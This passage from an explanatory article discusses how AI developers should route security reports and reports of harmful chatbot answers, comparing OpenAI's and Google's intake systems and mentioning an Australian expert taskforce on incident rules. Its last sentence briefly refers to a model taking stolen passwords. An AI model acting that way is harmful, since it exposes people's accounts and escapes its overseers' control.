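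The main argument against having one team handle both security reports and reports of bad answers is volume. Anyone can get a strange answer from a chatbot in a minute, and so many reports of them could cause the team to overlook one about a stolen inbox. The two kinds of report also need different treatment. Engineers usually keep a vulnerability secret until they have repaired it, while a dangerous medical answer may call for a doctor's opinion and a prompt public warning. Security engineers have no special ability to judge advice about antidepressants.

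These objections apply to having one team do all the work, but much less to having one address for reports, with staff who pass each report to the right specialists and stay responsible for it until somebody replies. OpenAI's arrangement for transferring reports is fairly close to this, although the difference in rewards still affects which flaws outsiders look for. No company has published how many reports it transfers or how long they take, so there is no measured comparison between OpenAI's system and Google's combined one.

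OpenAI had to send the Medicare warning to a government, so a shared address inside a company would not have sped it up. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI is setting up a taskforce of outside Australian experts, which is due to propose better rules before the end of 2026 for reporting such incidents. Those rules will need to specify how soon a developer must send a preliminary warning and to which office, because an agency can start changing stolen passwords long before anyone knows why a model took them.
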